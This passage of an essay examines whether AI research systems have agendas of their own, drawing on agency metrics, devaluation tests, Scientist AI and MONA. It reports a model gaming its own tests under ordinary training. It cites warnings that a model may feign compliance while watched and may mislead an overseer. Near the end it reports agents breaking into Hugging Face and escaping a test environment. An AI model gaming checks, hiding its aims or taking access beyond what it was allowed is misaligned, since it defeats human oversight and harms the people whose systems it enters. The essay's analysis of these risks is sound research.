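### Whose standard, and whose verdict?

| System | Where the standard of interest came from | Who or what judged the results | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM | Rules that Lenat wrote | Lenat | Altered versions of itself |
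| Graffiti | A rule that Fajtlowicz wrote, applied to its own stored conjectures | Mathematicians who chose to work on them | Nothing |
| FERMAT | Scoring programs selected for rediscovering known concepts | A list that people made | Random choice and HR's measures |
| STP | The prover's own success rate | Lean and collections of problems | Earlier provers |
| MECA | Instructions, and language models acting as critics | An unspecified evaluator and an automated prover | Drafting and revising |
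| Major-conjecture framework | Instructions, and GPT Pro's scores | GPT Pro and Lean | Nothing |
| Theorem graph | Instructions, and a record of past theorems | Three language models and one mathematician | The same model without the graph |

Every system here depends at least partly on people for its standard for choosing questions. STP and the program of Poesia and colleagues depend on people least, and they judge questions by difficulty. FERMAT's scoring programs learned what people value only from a yes or no about each concept on a list. The agents built on language models learned far more about people's taste from millions of papers, but their prompts also specify what counts as interesting, so it is hard to tell how much of their judgement is learned and how much comes from the prompt.

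The best evidence that anyone wanted the questions is for Graffiti, which used the simplest standard for choosing them. This may be partly because people have had decades to respond to it. Graffiti also worked in a part of mathematics where a short inequality between familiar quantities can be a good problem, much as AM worked in an area where small changes to Lisp programs gave good concepts. It would be a mistake to expect the same rule to produce something like the modularity conjecture.

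### Looking past the next question

AM and Graffiti choose without estimating what a concept or conjecture will lead to. They can still respond to change at once. If someone adds a graph to Graffiti's collection, the program drops conjectures that the graph refutes and may keep ones it would previously have rejected. It does this without retraining or forecasting, because it applies its rule to the current collection every time.

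FERMAT takes later consequences into account only while its scoring program evolves. A scoring program that rates the number of divisors highly gets credit for the primes if the run later reaches them. Once evolution is over, the program just scores what it is given. If the researchers removed the primes and everything built on them from the list, the finished program would keep rating the number of divisors highly until they evolved a new program. STP's training works one statement at a time. The harder statements later improve the prover, but Dong and Ma planned that, and the question-setter doesn't need to estimate it.

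The language-model agents come closer to looking ahead. MECA's final critic has to state how valuable a proof or a refutation would be. Kambhamettu and colleagues required each agent to write down what would follow if its conjecture were true, along with a possible route to a proof. A model could have used these forecasts to choose between candidate conjectures. But on average the agents first drafted their conjectures more than 80% of the way through a run, so they may often have chosen a conjecture before writing the forecasts. The judges saw only the statements of the conjectures and the referees' objections, so the quality of the forecasts did not affect the ratings.

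No agent in these studies had to deal with later consequences of its choice either. The theorem-graph agent stops after one conjecture. MECA plans several directions at the start so that they do not duplicate one another, then develops each separately. AM made no forecasts, but unlike these agents, it had an agenda that carried over from one discovery to the next.

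## What would show that an AI's research agenda is its own?

AM's agenda carried over from one discovery to the next, but few people would call it AM's own. Lenat's rules put every task on it, and AM would have worked through the list whether or not numbers were useful to anyone. An agenda is more fully a system's own if the system sticks to it because of what the work would lead to, and if its preference for those results is not just the preference of whoever wrote its latest instructions. Researchers can test whether a system responds to the effects of its actions, but finding out whose preference explains the response is harder.

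### If the effects were different

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent when it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice, so it goes where it meant to with probability 0.75 and slides the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of cheese is

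0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or changes the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. Either change makes left the better choice. A mouse that finds out about the change and switches is an agent by this definition, and one that keeps choosing right is not.

The mouse does have to learn of the change, perhaps over repeated trials, and this makes trained programs hard to classify. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will not adapt. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they say that a program trained by trial and error is generally not an agent once its training stops, but that the training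 process is. If a company trained a model to pick questions that attract citations and then froze it, the agent in this sense might be the company's training process, and the agenda would be the company's.

A language model is harder to classify. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same while people use it, but its answers can change when its prompt describes a change in the effects of its choices.

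MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, made the matter one of degree. They ask how much better you can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal, with some level of competence, than by supposing that it chooses at random. For one choice among n options, the score is

max over β of E[log p_β(choice)] − log(1/n).

Here p_β is the probability that a hypothetical agent pursuing the goal would make the choice, β is how reliably that agent picks the better option, and E averages over the choices the system actually makes. Suppose the cheese is on each side equally often, there is no ice, and a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19.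 A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options. A system always scores zero for a goal that its actions cannot affect.

MacDermott and colleagues found that a perfect player's goal-directedness score in a small grid world fell as they widened the target, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. Similarly, a system that picks a good research question from a list of mostly good ones gives little evidence that it cares which questions are good.

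The score also depends on how the environment varies. A mouse that always turns right scores 0.69 if the cheese is always on the right, and zero if the cheese is equally often on each side. MacDermott and colleagues point out that it is no use measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes, since almost any fixed behaviour looks perfectly directed at itself. For a research agenda, one would have to measure the system's goal-directedness towards something the research changes, such as which theorems have proofs.

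### How hard a model tries

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested how fully models use their abilities on a goal that someone gives them. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

In one task, a model must build the tallest tower it can from two of up to five blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so a random tower averages 15 cm. If a separate test of how well the model measures implies that it could reach 17 cm, and it builds a 16 cm tower, it scores 0.5. Its tower may still be taller than that of a model that measures less accurately and scored 1.

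The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. On average, each model measured a block fewer times when it needed the height for a larger task than when finding the height was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The models date from early 2025, and current ones may well use more of their abilities.

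Everitt and colleagues note that they tested only goals stated in the prompt. This seriously limits what their results can show about a system's own agenda, because a low score could mean that the model has no goals or that it has different ones. A model might stop measuring early because its training rewarded finishing quickly. A research system that put little effort into an assigned problem might be indifferent to mathematics or might prefer another problem.

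### Spoiling the food

Psychologists have a way to test whether an animal is pursuing a goal or acting out of habit. In work that began with Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson in 1981, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food worthless to the rat, usually by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. Later they return the lever but give no food, so the rat cannot learn from the result of pressing. A rat that pressed to get the food should now press less, while one that pressed out of habit should carry on, because the habit does not depend on the food's value. Heavily trained animals often do carry on, according to *Navigation through the complex world* (2023).

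The test is valuable because the pressing looks the same beforehand. As *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes, the same action can come from a goal, a habit or both together. But passing the test doesn't show that the animal looked ahead. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that the animal might instead have a stored record of what each action tends to lead to. It could then value an action x by

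V(x) = Σ M(x, y) · U(y),

where M(x, y) is the stored expectation of getting outcome y after x, and U(y) is what y is worth now. When the food becomes worthless, U changes and the rat stops pressing at once, without simulating anything. To catch a rat of this kind, an experimenter has to change what leads to what and leave the worth of the food alone.

### After someone settles B

We can apply the same test to the mathematician with three questions. At the start, the expected returns were 0.9 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, and a short probe of C had a one in twenty chance of raising C's return to 20. Now another group settles B, so B's expected return falls to 0.

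If she looks ahead, she will probe C and fall back on A if the probe fails. This returns

0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1.855

before the cost of the probe, compared with 0.9 for A alone and 1 for attempting C without a probe. Other ways of choosing give different results.

| How she chooses | What she does after the news | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead | Probes C, then attempts C or A | 1.855 |
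| Follows the rule "probe the long shot, then do B" | Probes C, then attempts C or B | 1.0 |
| Crosses B off a list of stored estimates | Attempts C without a probe | 1.0 |
| Goes by habit | Stays with B | 0 |

Only falling back on A after a failed probe suggests that she has worked out what she would do after each result. Dropping B isn't enough, because someone who relies on stored estimates also drops it.

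Even that could come from a better rule, "probe the long shot, then take the best of what is left". A further change would show whether she is following this rule or looking ahead. Suppose someone shows that the simple case she planned to check holds for reasons unrelated to C's main idea. Every question is worth the same as before, but the probe would no longer give her any evidence about C. If she looks ahead, she will skip the probe and attempt C directly, for 1 against 0.9, whereas if she follows the rule, she will waste a week on the probe.

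### A model that can read the news

An experimenter giving this test to a language model would have to put the news about B in the prompt, and the model would almost certainly drop B. But its training text is full of people abandoning problems that someone else had solved, so dropping B is also the likely continuation of the prompt. And if the prompt gave all the probabilities and worths, calculating 1.855 would just be solving a posed problem.

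Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, address the same problem in psychiatry. Other researchers had found that GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read accounts of traumatic events and fell after it read relaxation exercises. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other companies what a person who read those texts would score. All three predicted both changes and their approximate sizes. The original result therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 was in something like an anxious state or was continuing a familiar kind of story.

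The same check would identify tests of problem choice that cannot show whether a model is planning. If other models, given the same news, predict that a mathematician would probe C and fall back on A, a model that does so might be planning, or it might only be reproducing what mathematicians do.

Schulz and Scheuber also propose a devaluation experiment for AI agents. Experimenters would use rewards to train two identical copies of an agent to respond to certain cues, one a little and the other a lot. They would then make the reward worthless, either by telling the copies or by letting them find out in a separate phase, and test them without feedback. As a control, they would give an untrained copy a written description of the training. If that copy behaved the same way, a description could have produced everything the training did. If the experimenters could find the part of the network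 that links a cue directly to a response, they would also switch it off and see whether the agent became sensitive to the outcome again. Schulz and Scheuber consider this last step the most informative because the input stays the same, so it cannot explain a change in behavior.

They have not run the experiment, and there seems to be no published devaluation test of an AI's choice of research questions. There is some reason to think a model could pass. Schulz and Scheuber cite an earlier study in which GPT-3, which is much weaker than today's systems, showed signs of using a model of which actions led to which outcomes to plan in a simple choice task.

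A model that passes would still be behaving as an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it changes its choices when it learns that their effects have changed, whatever the mechanism. This kind of pass is also mildly reassuring for people who worry about control, since it means that information in the prompt can redirect the model. But it wouldn't show whether the model preferred solving B or was serving a user who did.

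An experimenter could separate these by making two changes on different occasions. In one, another group settles B. In the other, B stays open, but the user who assigned it no longer cares about the answer and leaves the model free to work on anything.

| What drives the work on B | B is settled | The user loses interest |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Continues | Continues |
| The user's aim | Stops | Stops |
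| The system's own aim | Stops | Continues |

Only a system with its own aim in mathematics stops in one case and continues in the other, but this pattern is still not proof. A model might continue because it is playing a character it has read about, the dedicated mathematician who can't let a problem go. A model might also hide its aim. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with the wrong objectives may appear compliant because compliance is useful to it. Such a system would stop work on B when its user lost interest, at least while it thought someone was watching. The test is therefore better at detecting an open agenda than at ruling out a hidden one.

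### Who sets the agenda now

When models are allowed to choose their own goals, they choose rather differently from people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, the player picked one of six potions to attempt and then guessed the recipe. Harder potions needed four ingredients instead of two, and some recipes gave clues to others. The researchers did not pay the human players for learning recipes or tell them that a test would follow.

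The people gradually explored, and they differed a lot from one another. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept brewing it or did surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model were very similar. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as the human participants might, helped only a little. Repeating a known recipe makes sense for a player who wants as many successes as possible, so the models may have assumed that was the aim. A model that chose research questions this way would stay with questions it could already answer, whereas self-play provers look for ones they can barely prove.

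OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people still "set our research priorities" and "judge which ideas and results to pursue". It was announcing an "automated research intern", a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. That definition leaves the choice of problems to people. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it is less clear who would choose the problems then.

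Agents are nevertheless doing more of the work. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reports that they take on complex tasks and speed up experiments across OpenAI's research teams. In mid-August, the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Researchers who run many more experiments probably think less about each one, so agents may come to make more of the small choices without anyone deciding that they should.

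### Research proposals without goals

Some researchers want AI systems to help choose questions without acquiring agendas. In 2025, one group proposed removing the system's preferences, and another proposed having a person supply the foresight instead of the system.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a design called Scientist AI, in which one part would generate theories that explain the available data and another would use those theories to estimate how likely different answers to a question are. The system would make predictions without preferring any outcome or acting to bring one about. In the three-question example, Scientist AI would estimate the chances of success, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.01, and how much a probe would change them. The mathematician would assign the values 1, 10 and 100 and choose which question to pursue.

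But a system that proposes research has to rank its proposals. It could rank them by how much uncertainty each would remove, which requires no preferences about the world. By that standard, the probe of C does badly. Before the probe, the uncertainty about whether C will succeed is 0.081 bits. Afterwards it is 0.722 bits one time in twenty and zero otherwise, or 0.036 on average, so the probe removes about 0.045 bits. A probe that settled a trivial question with even odds would remove a whole bit, more than twenty times as much. Somebody would therefore have to tell the system which uncertainties matter, and the choice of question would depend on that person's taste.

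Scientist AI would also be easy to turn into an agent. A user could repeatedly ask which action would most increase the chance of some outcome and carry out each answer. A prediction can change what it predicts. If the system reports that a conjecture is hopeless, mathematicians may drop it and leave it unproved. Bengio and colleagues suggest having the system predict what would happen if nobody read its prediction. That removes the incentive to make predictions come true, but mathematicians might still follow a mistaken forecast. Training a network to predict well could also produce planning inside it, as training one to play Sokoban did.

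The other design is MONA, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced. Ordinary training by trial and error gives each step credit for whatever good results come later. MONA gives a step credit only for its immediate result and for an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be:

ordinary credit for step 1 = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …
MONA credit for step 1 = r₁ + a₁,

where r is the reward at each step and a₁ is the overseer's approval of step 1. The overseer looks ahead, and the system learns to take steps that the overseer would approve of.

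In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for code and then wrote the code, and the final reward depended on whether the code passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA removed this incentive because the code's later success did not add to the reward for writing the tests. A system that chooses its own research questions could similarly pick easy ones so that its later answers looked impressive. Under MONA, those answers would not reinforce the choice of easy questions.

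The drawback is that the system can be no more farsighted than its overseer. Once someone has settled B, ordinary training would on average credit the decision to probe C with 1.855. Suppose a MONA overseer sees no point in the probe and rates it at 0.5, but correctly rates a direct attempt at C at 1. The system would learn to skip the probe, losing 0.855 on average each time. This may be acceptable when the overseer is an expert in the field. It is worse in new circumstances, where foresight matters most and the overseer's taste is out of date.

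MONA also doesn't prevent the system from misleading the overseer in a single step, for example by describing a dull question as a deep one. If the overseer bases approval on how earlier projects turned out, later results influence the training again. For example, if grand descriptions had led to good reports in the past, the overseer might start to approve of them without knowing why they worked. And MONA wouldn't necessarily remove an aim that the model acquired in earlier training.

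### How far an agenda reaches

People could reasonably say that an AI system has a research agenda in any of three situations, and the differences between them matter more than whether we use the term.

An agenda may last for only one task. While working on a request, the system sets itself smaller questions, pursues some and drops others, and the agenda ends with the request. During its August run on the Riemann hypothesis, for example, Claude improved a bound that Sumner had not asked about, but only while working on what he had asked for. Agents already have agendas of this kind, but these are poor evidence that a system has an aim of its own, because their purpose comes from the request.

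An agenda may also persist across tasks, so that the system returns to the same question in a new session even though the user has asked for something else. It matters where the agenda is stored. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish changes in the text a model is reading, which disappear in a new conversation, from changes in its weights, which remain. An agenda kept in a file of notes that the system reads each morning is of the first kind, and anyone who can edit the file can change the agenda. If the system took up the same question with the notes deleted, the agenda would probably be in its weights.

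But repetition would not be enough, since copies of a model with the same taste tend to choose alike, as they did in the potion game. The evidence would be stronger if the system repeatedly gave up an easy success on its assigned task to make progress on its question, and stopped doing so once somebody settled the question, because taste alone would not explain this well.

Finally, a system might seek resources for its agenda, such as more computing power, access to other machines or mathematicians' time. This is the behavior that worries people who accept Soares's argument about obstacles. AI agents have already gained access without permission. Engadget reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German coding forum, and that its models had earlier escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

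Taking resources does not prove that an AI has its own agenda, though. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. If so, they broke in for the sake of a task that people had set. Similarly, an agent that took over computers to prove an assigned theorem would be pursuing somebody else's agenda, even though it would be just as dangerous as one pursuing its own.

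The devaluation test could help here too. Suppose a system keeps requesting computing time for a question it chose, and then another group publishes the answer. If the requests stop, the system probably wanted the time for that question. If they continue, they may come from a habit that training rewarded, or the system may have another use for the time, and its owners would need to find out which.
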